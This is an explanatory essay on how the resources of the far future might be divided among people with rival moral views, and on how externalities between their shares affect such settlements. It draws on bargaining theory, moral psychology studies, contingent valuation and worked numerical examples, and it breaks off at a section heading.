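# Dividing the future among rival moral views when each cares what the others do

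## What dividing the future among moral views means

Dividing the future among moral views is a proposal for sharing the resources of the very long term among people who disagree about ethics. Those resources include the Earth and, if people or their successors settle space, the energy and matter of other stars and galaxies. The people who hold each moral view receive a share to use as they see fit, so they do not have to settle their disagreement first. Discussion of the proposal draws on moral philosophy, the economics of preferences about other people, and bargaining theory.

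*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, gives a short example. Suppose that most people hold fairly common-sense ethical views, while a smaller group holds total utilitarianism, the theory that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing. The common-sense group turns the Milky Way into a utopia by its own standards, and the total utilitarians do the same by theirs with every other reachable galaxy. Each group then gets a future very close to the best it could have had. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the groups might reach this division through some sort of trade, even if one were much smaller than the other.

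In a summary of the essay, MacAskill gives a smaller-scale variant in which environmentalists keep the Earth and total utilitarians spread to distant galaxies.

A view's *share* is the part of the future's resources that it controls, also called its *territory* when the share is a region of space. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* explains in a footnote that the bargaining would mostly come before widespread space settlement, so the parties would be exchanging claims and options on places nobody has reached. A *plain division* is a settlement that assigns shares but sets no rules on what people do inside them. A *conduct term* is a clause that limits or requires something inside another view's share. The Milky Way example is a plain division because it has no conduct terms.

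### Near resources for everyday values, distant ones for cosmic values

Eleven weeks later, Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025) applied a similar idea to the cosmos. Nardo places human values on a spectrum from mundane to exotic. Mundane values, such as raising children or partying at the weekend, saturate at human-scale quantities, give most weight to the near future and attach to actual physical things. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, grow with resources without saturating, give all times equal weight and apply equally to minds that run on neurons or on computers. Resources also lie on a spectrum, from near to distant. Nardo calls it a happy coincidence that near resources suit mundane values and distant resources suit exotic ones.

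The result is ten levels, arranged as shells around the Earth. Level 0 is the present world without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty, where people still drive to school in cars. Level 3 adds material abundance, and by level 6 everything runs as a computer simulation. Level 8 might hold vast numbers of small minds in constant euphoria, and level 9 might hold no minds at all, only whatever arrangement of matter is best according to the most refined version of our values. Barriers to information keep those in the inner levels from learning about the outer ones. Nardo has in mind values that coexist within one person as well as values that divide groups, so the scheme also addresses moral uncertainty. Someone torn between two theories could want each to have its own region.

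In a toy calculation in a footnote to *Stratified Utopia*, mundane values count near resources 100 times as heavily as distant ones, and exotic values do the reverse, so owning everything would score 101 on either scale. If each side takes half of the near resources and half of the distant ones, each scores 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything near and the exotic side everything distant, each scores 100, about 99% of the maximum. Neither side ever reaches a point where it has enough, so the whole gain comes from the two sides caring about different places.

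Nardo presents this future as desirable more than probable, and puts its likelihood at about 5%. That figure is the product of four guesses: 75% that resources go to the values whose holders care about them most, 50% that both kinds of value have comparable influence when the allocation happens, 45% that they still call for different resources by then, and 30% that the allocation lasts. Nardo calls the multiplication naive, which is fair, since the four questions are hardly independent.

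### Why a small share is enough for some views

The Milky Way example has another source of gain because one of its two groups can have enough. On a *linear view*, twice the resources are worth twice as much. On a *bounded view*, value approaches a ceiling, so a small share of the resources can secure most of the possible value. Total utilitarianism is at least roughly linear. The common-sense view in the example has to be bounded, or its holders would want more than one galaxy.

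Forethought's companion essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, provides a scale for comparing the two. It measures futures against the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *near-best future* has at least 90% of that value, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50%. A future has 90% of the value if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of extinction. Different moral views rank futures differently, so a future can be near-best on one view and close to worthless on another.

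The same essay puts the number of galaxies that humanity could ever affect at 20 billion. Controlling *n* galaxies might, for example, achieve *n*/(*n* + 1) of the maximum possible value on a bounded view, and *n* divided by 20 billion on a linear view. The bounded formula is invented, but any curve that flattens early would do.

| Galaxies controlled | Bounded view | Linear view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.000000005% |
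| 9 | 90% | 0.000000045% |
| 10 billion | almost 100% | 50% |
| 18 billion | almost 100% | 90% |

Nine galaxies, less than one part in two billion of the total, are enough to give the bounded view a near-best future. The linear view loses almost no value without them. So one bounded view and one linear view can each get nearly all the value possible by its own standard.

A linear view gets value only in proportion to its share of the future. If two linear views see no worth in what the other does, their percentages add up to 100, so they cannot both reach 90. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore expect little mutual benefit from compromise where linear views prevail, and they worry that such views will become common. Once people are rich enough to satisfy every desire that saturates, only the desires that don't saturate will be left, and these need not be noble, since someone might simply want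 to collect galaxies.

Views that are bounded in practice may also be rarer than they seem. Forethought points out that if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, then everything humanity could do moves the total only a tiny distance along the curve. Over that distance the curve is almost straight, so the view behaves like a linear one. Nine galaxies can satisfy a view only if its ceiling applies to something smaller, such as the difference that humanity makes.

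### The assumption behind the arithmetic

Each percentage in the table depends only on what a view controls. The calculation therefore assumes that every view is *self-contained*, meaning that a settlement's value by that view's standards depends only on what happens in its own share. If a view is not self-contained, the calculation must also include *cross-share effects*, which are gains or losses, by that view's standards, from events in other views' shares. Economists call such effects externalities.

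Total utilitarianism, one of the two views in the original example, is not self-contained, because it counts wellbeing wherever it occurs, including in the Milky Way. This does not undermine the example, since utilitarians regard a galaxy of happy people as a small bonus. But the common-sense group has given up almost 20 billion galaxies, and the example works only if its members can accept whatever the utilitarians build there. They can if they regard a galaxy full of euphoric machines as merely a waste, since they lose nothing they were counting on, but not if they regard it as an abomination, since the division could create almost 20 billion such galaxies.

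Whether dividing the future can satisfy MacAskill's environmentalists depends on exactly what they value. If they want to preserve existing ecosystems, they can keep the Earth and be content. But *No Easy Eutopia* also mentions environmentalist and suffering-focused views on which widespread settlement of other star systems might be a moral catastrophe however those systems were allocated, because the only good outcome would be to leave most of the reachable cosmos as a nature preserve.

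A reader raised a version of this objection in the comments on *Stratified Utopia*, writing that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative", meaning that each is worse than nothing by the other's standards. Suppose one person thinks the natural world is a pit of suffering and another thinks life in a fully AI-managed environment is a kind of torture for everyone in it. Giving each their own region does not help, because each region contains what the other most wants to prevent.

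Nardo replied that the proposal depends on what values people actually hold. Nardo said that some people, such as Brian Tomasik, who writes about wild animal suffering, do see nature as full of suffering, but that they tend to care about scale and the long term, and so would care far more about distant resources than about the Earth. One could construct a set of values that assigns −1 if suffering exists on Earth and 0 otherwise. Nardo had no good answer to that case but thought it rare in practice. Contested sacred sites seemed a more common problem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

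I don't think

 the first part of this reply meets the objection. It treats caring about distant galaxies as a wish to control them. Someone who wants to prevent suffering cares about those galaxies because suffering could occur there, in anybody's share, and receiving some of them leaves the suffering in the others where it was. The awkward case is also less contrived than it sounds. Without the words "on Earth", it is close to a familiar kind of *suffering-focused view*, one that gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods.

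The remaining claim is that such views are rare. The reader replied that this is an empirical question, and neither of them offered a count. *No Easy Eutopia* gives some indirect evidence by listing what various outlooks find catastrophic about the present world. Many religious people deplore that most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none, conservatives that most people violate norms of sexual propriety, and opponents of abortion that more than 70 million abortions take place each year. All of these complaints are about what other people do, so moral concern about others' behavior is common. But judging the world to be bad on balance goes further than complaining about it, and Forethought adds that these outlooks need not rate the present world as worse than extinction. The list also doesn't show whether people would mind as much if these things happened in a galaxy they will never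 see.

### Two ways for a view to look outward

The self-containment assumption can fail in two ways, and the difference matters when repairing a settlement. Both concern a view's *axiology*, its theory of which outcomes are better than others.

Some moral views add up good and bad across all places, so they add the value of events in other shares to the value of their own share, or subtract it if the events are bad. This is *additive outside concern*. Suppose a group values its own territory at 10 and a practice next door at −4. The settlement is worth 6 to the group, and ending the practice would raise that to 10. An improvement at home worth 2 adds 2 whether or not the practice continues. Suffering-focused views often have this form. A *condemning view*, which holds a practice to be wrong wherever it occurs, can also have it if each occurrence lowers the settlement's value by a fixed amount.

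On other views, the worth of what happens in one share depends on what happens in the others. These are *non-separable views* in the strict sense, and the simplest example ranks worlds by average wellbeing. Suppose a group's territory contains ten people at wellbeing level 6, and the group is considering adding ten more at level 5. If the rest of the world consists of ten people at level 2, the addition raises the average from 4 to about 4.3. If those ten people are at level 8 instead, the same addition lowers the average from 7 to about 6.3. The group cannot tell whether its plan is an improvement until it knows how well off people elsewhere are.

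Let *x*₁ stand for what happens in a view's own share, and *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on for what happens in the others. A self-contained view has a value of the form *f*(*x*₁). A view with additive outside concern has a value of the form *f*(*x*₁) + *g*(*x*₂) + *h*(*x*₃) and so on. The value of a strictly non-separable view can't be written as a sum of that form. A conduct term that removes one bad item therefore has a fixed worth on an additive view, but on a non-separable view its worth can change with what happens in a third share.

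Philosophers usually draw this distinction in terms of persons rather than territories. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, ask whether the value of a world is just the sum of the values that individual entities contribute, a question they call "a central dividing line in axiology". It is the sum according to total utilitarianism, prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, and critical-level views, on which a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold. It is not according to average utilitarianism, rank-discounted views, which weight people by their place in the order from worst off to best off, and variable value views, on which the worth of additional people depends on how many there already are. The paper *Person-affecting utilitarianism* states the condition that additive views meet: the contribution that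 any person or group makes to the goodness of the world is independent of how well other people fare. A view that adds up over persons also adds up over territories, since a territory's total is the sum over the people in it. But a view can add up over territories without adding up over persons, for example if it takes account of inequality within each territory and then adds the territories together.

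Bounded views can also be non-separable. This happens if the *n* in the formula *n*/(*n* + 1) counts all good galaxies, no matter who controls them. If nobody else has produced any, nine galaxies of one's own are worth 90% of the ceiling. If others have already produced 99, the same nine add less than 0.1% of the ceiling. The bounded view in the table was self-contained only because its ceiling applied to its own share.

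Economists also use "separable" in a weaker sense, which causes some confusion here. In *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a person's utility depends on their own choice and on the distribution of circumstances across the population. If the utility is separable in its self-centred part, and each person is too small to affect the population, they choose exactly as a selfish person would. The same person, put in charge of policy, might give up some personal prosperity for a better distribution. Someone whose utility is separable in this weaker sense can therefore still care a great deal about inequality, which is a non-separable concern in the strict sense.

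*On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (2018) reports a finding by Dufwenberg and colleagues that, in perfectly competitive markets and for a certain class of utility functions, people who care about others behave as if they did not. Preferences about what other people have or do, which philosophers call *external preferences*, can therefore have no effect on what their holders buy and sell. This makes ordinary economic behaviour poor evidence that a view is self-contained. The finding may not carry over to a division of galaxies, because the holder of a cosmic share is hardly a small trader in a large market.

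## Finding out what each view minds in other shares

Two groups can object to the same practice in the same words and still need different things from a settlement. Suppose the people who control one share create minds to serve them. The servants enjoy the work, want no other life and would say so if asked. A group in another share says this is wrong. A negotiator cannot tell from that objection alone whether keeping the servants out of the group's sight would be enough, or whether the practice would have to be abolished.

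A negotiator can find out what a group minds in other shares by describing two possible futures that differ in a single respect and asking the group which is worse. Five such comparisons reveal most of what the negotiator needs to know.

### Sorting an objection to willing servants

The first thing to find out is whether the group minds the servants' existence or only hearing about them. In one future the servants exist and nobody outside ever finds out. In another there are no servants, but everyone outside believes there are. People who find the first future worse object to the act, and people who find the second worse object to the knowledge. Nardo's barriers to information would help only with the second objection. Even then, they would protect the negotiators' descendants but not the negotiators themselves, who know what the settlement permits.

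The next comparison is between a future containing one servant and a future containing a million. For some objectors the loss grows in proportion to the number of servants, while for others the first servant causes the whole loss, as in Nardo's −1-or-0 example. A partial ban benefits these two kinds of objector very differently. If each of 1,000 shares has an independent 1% chance of containing servants, ten shares will have them on average, and the chance that at least one does is 99.996%. If a conduct term halves the risk in each share, the average falls to five, which halves the expected loss for objectors whose loss grows with the number. The chance of at least one falls only to 99.3%, so the single-instance objectors gain almost nothing. Their view is also non-separable in the strict sense, since a second servant adds no loss once the first exists.

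Willing servants are a good case for testing whether a group's objection depends on there being a victim, because the servants don't complain. The test is to ask whether the group would still object if machines that feel nothing did the same work. If it wouldn't, it was objecting on the servants' behalf, perhaps because someone else chose their desires for them. It might then accept terms that improve the servants' position, such as a right to quit or to change what they want. If the group objects just as strongly to the machines, it is worried about something else, such as what being obeyed does to the masters, and improving the servants' lives won't help. A later section discusses whether an objection without a victim should count.

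Now suppose that the servants live in a galaxy where nothing can ever travel to or from the group's share, though the group still knows about them. If the group stops objecting, it may have been afraid, since an owner with billions of obedient servants could raise an army. Or its members may feel responsible only for wrongs they could stop. These explanations can be tested with a second case, in which the galaxy is within reach but nothing in it will ever spread. A group that feared invasion still won't object, while one that feels responsible will object again. Separating the territories removes the fear but may not remove the sense of responsibility, because anyone who signs a settlement that permits servants had a chance to prevent them, however far apart the shares later drift. If the group objects just as strongly in every version, distance is irrelevant to it.

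The last comparison tests for rivalry, since a share full of tireless servants may build more splendid cities than its neighbours can. The group compares a future in which its neighbours keep servants but live modestly with one in which they have no servants but enjoy the same splendour by other means. If the group finds the second future worse, it objects to being outdone, and a ban on servants would not satisfy it. Nardo doubts that such rivalry would set off a scramble for galaxies. People display wealth more through the price of what they own than through its quantity. A race would also use up both sides' resources without changing their ranks, so both gain by agreeing not to race.

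Rivalry and self-interest can be hard to recognise, even in oneself. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the label "not in my back yard" to people who would oppose a large future because they expect crowding to make their own lives worse. Its author suspects that some people turn "I wouldn't want to live in a large, mediocre world" into the nobler-sounding view that average welfare matters more than total welfare. A commenter replied that the Milky Way alone has enough stars to give everyone now alive a solar system, so material self-interest can hardly explain opposition to settling distant galaxies. The commenter thought people were more likely to be motivated by a taste for a clean, untouched universe or by discomfort at being vastly richer than everyone else.

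Many groups will have several concerns at once. The comparisons then need to measure how much of its own share a group would give up to move from the worse future to the better one. Even if we leave deliberate exaggeration for later and assume people answer honestly, the available evidence covers only parts of this procedure.

### Whether wrongs seem less wrong far away

*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) provides the most direct evidence on how distance affects moral judgment. It reports interviews with 237 adults in five small-scale communities across South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia, as well as in a Ukrainian village and urban California. Interviewers read out seven short stories about clear wrongs, including a theft, a rape and a man beating his wife without provocation. Participants rated each act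 on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society.

In all seven societies, distance in space or time made the acts seem less bad. The researchers call this *moral parochialism* and argue that it evolved because condemning a neighbour can deter future wrongs and win allies, while condemning a distant stranger achieves little. Construal level theory, a rival account in psychology, predicts the opposite because it holds that people think about remote events more abstractly and therefore in more moral terms. Even so, participants in every society did not generally find distant wrongs acceptable.

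Piazza and Sousa (2016) reanalysed the same data in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial* and drew the opposite conclusion. They took the acts that participants had first judged bad or extremely bad and counted how many of those judgements the participants kept.

| Society | Still judged wrong when far away | Judged at least as bad when far away |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' (Bolivia) | 84% | 67% |
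| Shuar (Ecuador) | 92% | 75% |
| Karo Batak (Indonesia) | 91% | 63% |
| Storozhnitsa (Ukraine) | 88% | 57% |
| Sursurunga (Melanesia) | 98% | 82% |
| Yasawa (Fiji) | 83% | 73% |
| California | 89% | 80% |

A simple average over the seven sites suggests that distance softened about 29% of the judgements, including about 11% that changed from wrong to not wrong. Piazza and Sousa argue that a theory about human nature cannot rest on a minority of responses.

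Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues reply in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016) that they never predicted that most people would change their answers, only that most changes would be in one direction. When the act was moved far away, the proportion of participants who softened their judgement was more than 11 times the proportion who hardened it. The two sides' counts are hard to reconcile. Piazza and Sousa's percentages imply roughly three softened judgements for every hardened one across all three changes, while the ratios in the reply run from four to eleven. Both sets of figures show more softening than hardening, though, and the two sides agree that most people still condemn a distant wrong, which is the main point for dividing the future.

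A later replication gives a better idea of how much distance matters, because it used a nine-point scale on which 1 meant extremely bad and 5 meant neither good nor bad. Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, interviewed 69 people on the streets of Los Angeles and 52 in Seoul about six of the seven wrongs. Moving the acts to a distant society raised the average rating from 1.98 to 2.23 in Los Angeles, about 8% of the way to neutral, and from 2.01 to 2.61 in Seoul, about 20% of the way. The samples were small and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance, but the ratings shifted in the same direction as in the earlier results.

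A 20% discount for distance would do very little to protect a plain division. If an objector's loss grows with quantity and a practice fills 20 billion distant galaxies, each counted at 80% of its full weight, the total loss is still 16 billion times the loss from one such galaxy nearby. This calculation assumes that points on a rating scale measure moral weight, which they may not. "Far away" also meant another society on Earth, so the discount might grow over cosmic distances, or it might already reach its full size just outside one's own community.

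The wrongs in these stories also have obvious victims who didn't consent, unlike the willing servants. *Folk Moral Objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to think this matters. It responds to experiments in which Sarkissian and colleagues told Americans about two judges who disagreed about whether a random stabbing was wrong, then asked how far they agreed that at least one judge must be mistaken. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 5.4 when both judges were American, 4.4 when one came from an isolated Amazonian culture and 3.2 when one was an alien. People seemed to become relativists as one judge's background became less familiar.

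Sousa and colleagues suspected that participants were imagining different acts. Some might have assumed, for instance, that the alien judge took the stabbing for a ritual to which the victim had agreed. When the researchers ruled out such misunderstandings, most participants again held that only one judge could be right, and further experiments linked this to whether participants saw the act as an injustice. People who disagree about contented servants may therefore disagree about whether the servants suffer an injustice, even before considering how far away they are. Someone may also believe an act is wrong everywhere without being willing to give anything up to prevent it.

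### Paying to protect places one will never visit

Economists have tried to measure that willingness in money. They use the terms *existence value* and *passive use value* for what something is worth to people who make no use of it. These people don't buy tickets or travel, so economists cannot infer the value from their behaviour and have to ask them.

The best-known attempt followed the wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in March 1989, which spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. The state government commissioned a survey for its lawsuit against Exxon. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues ran the survey and describe it in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003). It took 18 months to develop, and interviewers then visited 1,043 people across the United States for about 40 minutes each. The interviewers described the spill, including the estimated 75,000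 to 150,000 dead birds, and a plan for escort ships that would prevent a second spill of the same size over the next ten years. Then they asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan if it cost their household a stated one-time tax.

The share voting for the plan was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. The researchers estimated a median willingness to pay of about $30 per household and multiplied it by the number of English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion, which they considered a lower bound. By comparison, Hausman, Leonard and McFadden estimated the loss from missed recreation in the Sound at about $4 million. Only a third of respondents thought they were even somewhat likely to visit Alaska. About 29% would have paid no more than $5, but that group also includes people who doubted the plan would work or thought the oil companies should pay for all of it.

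Critics attacked the method, many of them in a volume that Exxon sponsored. A government panel co-chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that such surveys could be useful if they followed strict guidelines, most of which the Alaska team had already adopted. When another organisation repeated the survey two years later, the results were almost identical.

Some details bear on the sorting questions. People who expected a second spill to do more damage than the first would pay more, so quantity mattered to them. Participants in early discussion groups also cared about a threshold, whether the spill threatened any species with extinction, so the final questionnaire assured respondents that it did not threaten any of the bird species. The evidence on distance is weaker. *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, suggests that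 people may value such places out of stewardship or because they want future generations to enjoy them. Of these two motives, only stewardship would apply to a galaxy that nobody can visit.

The figures are also a poor guide to how much of its own share a group would give up. The highest price in the survey was $250, so nobody with an income over $25,000 could have agreed to pay more than 1% of it. Only 17 of the 1,043 respondents agreed to pay that much, but this doesn't show that the concern would be easy to satisfy.

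### Restricting what strangers choose

Some views mind what happens in other shares because people there may choose badly for themselves. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels isolated this concern in a laboratory in Cologne. Each of 303 participants decided which of three payment options to leave open to a stranger. In one set, the options were €15 in six months, €2 at once and €9 in six months, or €4 at once and €2 in six months. Participants could send the stranger advice, gained nothing by restricting the choice and would never meet the stranger.

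They removed the least patient option 33% of the time and the most patient only 5% of the time. About 38% never removed anything. Those who did interfere mostly believed they were helping, and they tended to impose their own ideals. Among those willing to restrict, the most patient allowed strangers to take about €1 less up front than the least patient did. The pattern also appeared in views on another country's taxes. In a group of 403 that included the original participants, 84% supported a higher tobacco tax in Switzerland, where they did not live, and 54% supported a higher alcohol tax there. Those who most often drank heavily were the least keen on the alcohol tax.

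The participants did take some account of what the strangers wanted. Ambuehl and colleagues found that they imposed much more patience on strangers who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than on strangers who said they were content to be impatient. A servant's contentment might similarly soften objections, at least among people who care about the servant's own good. It might not sway people who think the servant's designer also designed its contentment.

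How people interfere matters as well as whether they do. The University of Bergen's *Paternalistic preferences in the United States* describes an experiment with 14,000 participants that compared giving a mistaken person information with taking away their options. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) reports broad support for giving information. It classes about a third of the participants as libertarian paternalists, who will help only in ways that leave the choice open, and about half as welfarists, who go by the person's welfare. So a conduct term guaranteeing that servants hear about other ways to live might largely satisfy many people.

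### When no price is acceptable

Asking how much of its share a group would trade away assumes that the group is willing to trade. Psychologists call a value *sacred* if its holders refuse to weigh it against money or other ordinary goods. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend money on saving a dying boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of an administrator who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who saved him at once, because they found it offensive even to consider the trade.

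Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested the effect in a real conflict. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), they described hypothetical peace deals to about 600 Jewish settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinian refugees and students. The deals required concessions on matters many participants held sacred, such as land or the right of return. Among those participants, adding a material benefit to a deal increased violent opposition to it. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic sacrifice of something it held sacred.

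A group that regards servitude as an abomination might therefore take an offer of extra galaxies as an insult. We couldn't tell from its refusal which kind of objection it has, since people can hold a value sacred and still think a million violations worse than one. The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of distance, because they concerned land that the participants lived on or hoped to return to, and an enemy they knew. They most closely resemble Nardo's example of contested holy sites.

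### What long reflection might change

All of these researchers recorded what people thought within minutes or hours of asking them a question. A settlement dividing up galaxies would have to suit people who might have centuries to think, and there are reasons to think reflection could make them mind what others do with their shares either more or less.

Reflection could make people mind distant conduct more. If Fessler and colleagues are right that distance softens condemnation because condemning strangers never benefited those who did it, few people would defend the softening once they noticed it. The same researchers remark that people in many of these societies seem to endorse moral rules as universal in everyday conversation. On reflection, they might stick to those rules despite their milder reactions to distant conduct, and the 8% or 20% discount would disappear.

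Other objections might weaken because they rest on mistakes. Ambuehl and colleagues found that participants wrongly expected strangers to choose much as they would themselves. Among those willing to restrict strangers' choices, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their rules would constrain, against 9% of the least patient quarter. The bias persisted even when the researchers told participants what strangers actually chose. People may also need time to think about the facts. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2025) varied thinking time for the people facing restrictions, who made a risky decision either on the spot or after a day. The equivalent for outside concerns would be to give the objectors longer to think.

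Reflection may also change the values themselves. Nardo suggests that people who absorb more fundamental physics may come to see any particular place as less special, and that people who spend a lot of time with AIs may come to care about minds regardless of what they run on. The first change could weaken attachment to holy sites, and the second could create new objections to artificial servants. Some values may withstand reflection, and Nardo expects the wish to protect one's family to be one of them.

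The evidence is therefore most useful for describing people's initial views. It is enough to reject the assumption that ordinary people care only about what happens near them, but a negotiator can't use it to work out what share of considered views will condemn a practice in another galaxy. We don't need a survey for a fully stated theory such as total utilitarianism, since we can derive its verdicts on the five comparisons, but most people hold no view that definite. A more informative study would ask people to compare the five pairs of futures, let them hear the best arguments on each side, and ask them again some months later.

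## Calculating what a plain division secures

Once a negotiator knows how much a view minds what others do, a short formula gives the worth of a plain division by that view's standards. Take a linear view that controls a share *s* of all resources. Score each unit of resources at 1 if the view puts it to its own best use and at 0 if it lies empty. Let *e* be the score, on the same scale, of a unit that somebody else uses. Full control of everything would score 1. A plain division gives the view *s* from its own share and (1 − *s*)*e* from everyone else's, so it secures

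*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*

of what full control would give. For a self-contained view *e* is 0 and the formula reduces to *s*.

If *e* is negative, losses from the other shares can cancel everything the view gains from its own. The total is zero when *e* = −*s*/(1 − *s*), which is −0.2/0.8, or −0.25, for a 20% share. At that point, other people's use of a unit is only a quarter as bad as the view's own best use is good.

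| Share | Break-even value of *e* |
|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 |
| 5% | −0.05 |
| 20% | −0.25 |
| 50% | −1 |
| 60% | −1.5 |

A negative total means that the view's supporters would rather leave all the resources empty, including their own share. Whether they should still sign depends on what would happen without a settlement. If nobody would leave the solar system, they should refuse. If the others would take everything, the view would score *e*, which is less than *s* + (1 − *s*)*e* as long as *e* is below 1. The supporters should then sign however much they hate what the others do, so a signature is weak evidence that a party likes the result.

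*e* can fall to −0.25 even when others devote most of their resources to happiness. MacAskill (2025), in the collected edition of *Better Futures*, puts the weight that suffering should get under moral uncertainty at roughly four to ten times that of happiness. Suppose others devote a fraction *b* of each unit to suffering and the rest to happiness as good as the view's own best use. With a weight of ten, the unit is worth (1 − *b*) − 10*b*, which reaches −0.25 when *b* is about 11%. With a weight of four, *b* has to reach 25%. If the happiness is worth less than the view's own best use, smaller fractions are enough.

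*e* can also be positive. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values the simulations a thousand times as much. If everyone chooses simulations, each secures a millionth of what full control would give, but if everyone chooses the shared good, each secures a thousandth, which is a thousand times better. By contrast, two linear views that each hold half the resources and see no value in each other's projects already secure 50% of what full control would give, so no trade can do more than double what they have.

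Similar values don't guarantee a high *e*. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which deity deserves it. Each might score the other's temples at 0 or below.

### Three views and their starting scores

The formula needs adjusting when there are several neighbours and not every view is linear. The following example has three parties, and later sections use it again.

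T is a linear total-welfare view with 60% of the resources. It values each unit K controls at 0.1, and its followers have a practice that K condemns, such as keeping willing servants.

S is a suffering-focused view with a 20% share, which it leaves empty. The best outcome for S is no suffering anywhere, which scores 0, and the outcome in which T runs everything scores −1. The original scale doesn't work for S because it scores a view's own best use of a unit as 1, and for S that use is worth 0.

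K is a condemning view with the remaining 20%. It needs only 5% to achieve all its goals within its own share, which contains no suffering. K's loss from T's share, as a fraction of K's total value, is half the size of that share, so T's 60% causes a loss of 0.30.

| Score of | From T's 60% | From S's 20% | From K's 20% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.60 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| S | −0.60 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
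| K | −0.30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

S benefits from its own share only because T doesn't have it. If T held that 20% as well, S would score −0.80. K does well because it cares mainly about its own share, which is four times what it needs.

These scores depend heavily on the assumptions, as a few changes show.

| Assumption | T | S | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.62 | −0.60 | 0.70 |
| K loses all of T's share instead of half | 0.62 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
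| K loses everything from a single instance | 0.62 | −0.60 | 0 |
| T takes the 15% that K doesn't need | 0.755 | −0.75 | 0.625 |
| S takes that 15% instead | 0.605 | −0.60 | 0.70 |
| Each party gets a third | 0.37 | −0.33 | 0.83 |

K's surplus land matters to everyone. While K holds it, it contains neither suffering nor the practice that K condemns. If T takes it, both S and K lose. If S takes it, only T loses, and by just 0.015.

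Only a reallocation that ends the practice altogether can help the K that loses everything from a single instance. The later section on bargaining over conduct covers that possibility.

Some respectable bounded views behave almost as badly as this seemingly fanatical one, depending on how they combine good and bad things. Take the earlier formula *n*/(*n* + 1) and suppose that bad things approach a floor in the same way that good things approach a ceiling. A future contains ten galaxies of good things and one of bad. A view that combines them *jointly* subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the formula, which gives 9/10. A view that combines them *separately* applies the formula to each and then subtracts, which gives 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41. On the second view, five good galaxies with nothing bad would be better than this future, because they score 5/6.

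MacAskill gives the extreme case of a civilisation spanning 10²² stars in which everything is good except the equivalent of one star system. If one star system of good things gets halfway to the ceiling, one star system of bad things gets halfway to the floor, and the separately combining view loses half its possible value. A plain division lets each party do as it likes with billions of galaxies, so a view of this kind is unlikely to do better under such a division.

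Joint combination avoids the problem but has an odd result when good and bad almost balance across millions of galaxies. Adding one star system of good things can then raise the future from no better than extinction to near-best.

### Why the three scores cannot be added

Each score uses its own unit, so a settlement whose scores add up to more than the first row's 0.72 isn't necessarily better. T's unit is the value of running everything itself, while S's is the badness of T running everything. The example doesn't specify how the two units compare.

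The choice of unit can even reverse the answer. When T takes the 15% that K doesn't need, T gains 0.135, S loses 0.15 and K loses 0.075. The sum falls by 0.09, so the transfer looks bad. If we rescale S's values so that T running everything scores −0.1 instead of −1, S's opinions stay the same but its loss shrinks to 0.015. The sum then rises by 0.045, so the transfer looks good.

S's score also doesn't measure how much suffering there is. S would score −0.60 whether T's civilisation contained vast torture chambers or only an occasional headache, because the scale's worst point, −1, is whatever T would do if it ran everything. A reform that removed 99% of the suffering would raise S's score to −0.006 on the old scale, but S would still score −0.60 on a new scale with the reformed T running everything at −1.

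A standard remedy is to put every view on the first section's scale, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. MacAskill uses it to illustrate decisions under moral uncertainty. In his example, a common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 on three equally weighted views. The average is about 0.53, so a guaranteed utopia is as good as a 53% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. But the worst feasible future scores −10,000 on the third view and −1 on the other two. If we rescale the third view so that its worst future is also at −1, its values for good futures shrink almost to 0, and the 53% becomes 40%.

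The remedy isn't available for S. S's best feasible future is an empty universe, so extinction would have to score both 0 and 1.

Some settlements can be compared without a common unit. If one settlement gives every party a higher score than another, it is better by everyone's standards. But most interesting choices make some party worse off.

### What counts as a proportional portion

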